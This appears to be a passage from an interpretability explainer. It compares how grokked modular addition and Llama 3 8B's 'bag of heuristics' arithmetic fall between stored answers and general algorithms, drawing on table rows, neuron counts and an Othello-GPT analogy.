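| Modular addition before grokking | Mostly wrong | Little | Losing the key frequencies does little harm | Mostly recall |
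| Bag of heuristics for arithmetic | Probably many right | Large, but with many separate rules | Most harm where the lost rules apply | Hard to separate |
| Modular addition after grokking | Nearly all right | Very large | Losing the key frequencies ruins all sums | Memorized answers mostly gone |

There are about a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and Llama 3 8B uses only a few thousand important neurons to add them and perform other operations. That is far fewer than one neuron per pair, so the bag of heuristics is evidence against the retrieval of stored answers, even though each rule is itself a small stored item. It is also not a compact algorithm, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 1,160, so a wider range of numbers would need more rules.

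"Shallow correlation" is also a poor description of many of these rules. An answer's last digit is a property of the sum, much as Othello-GPT's patterns are properties of the board. Each rule covers fewer cases than a general method would, but that is a difference of degree. A mechanism can therefore consist largely of stored pieces and still calculate answers that the model never stored.
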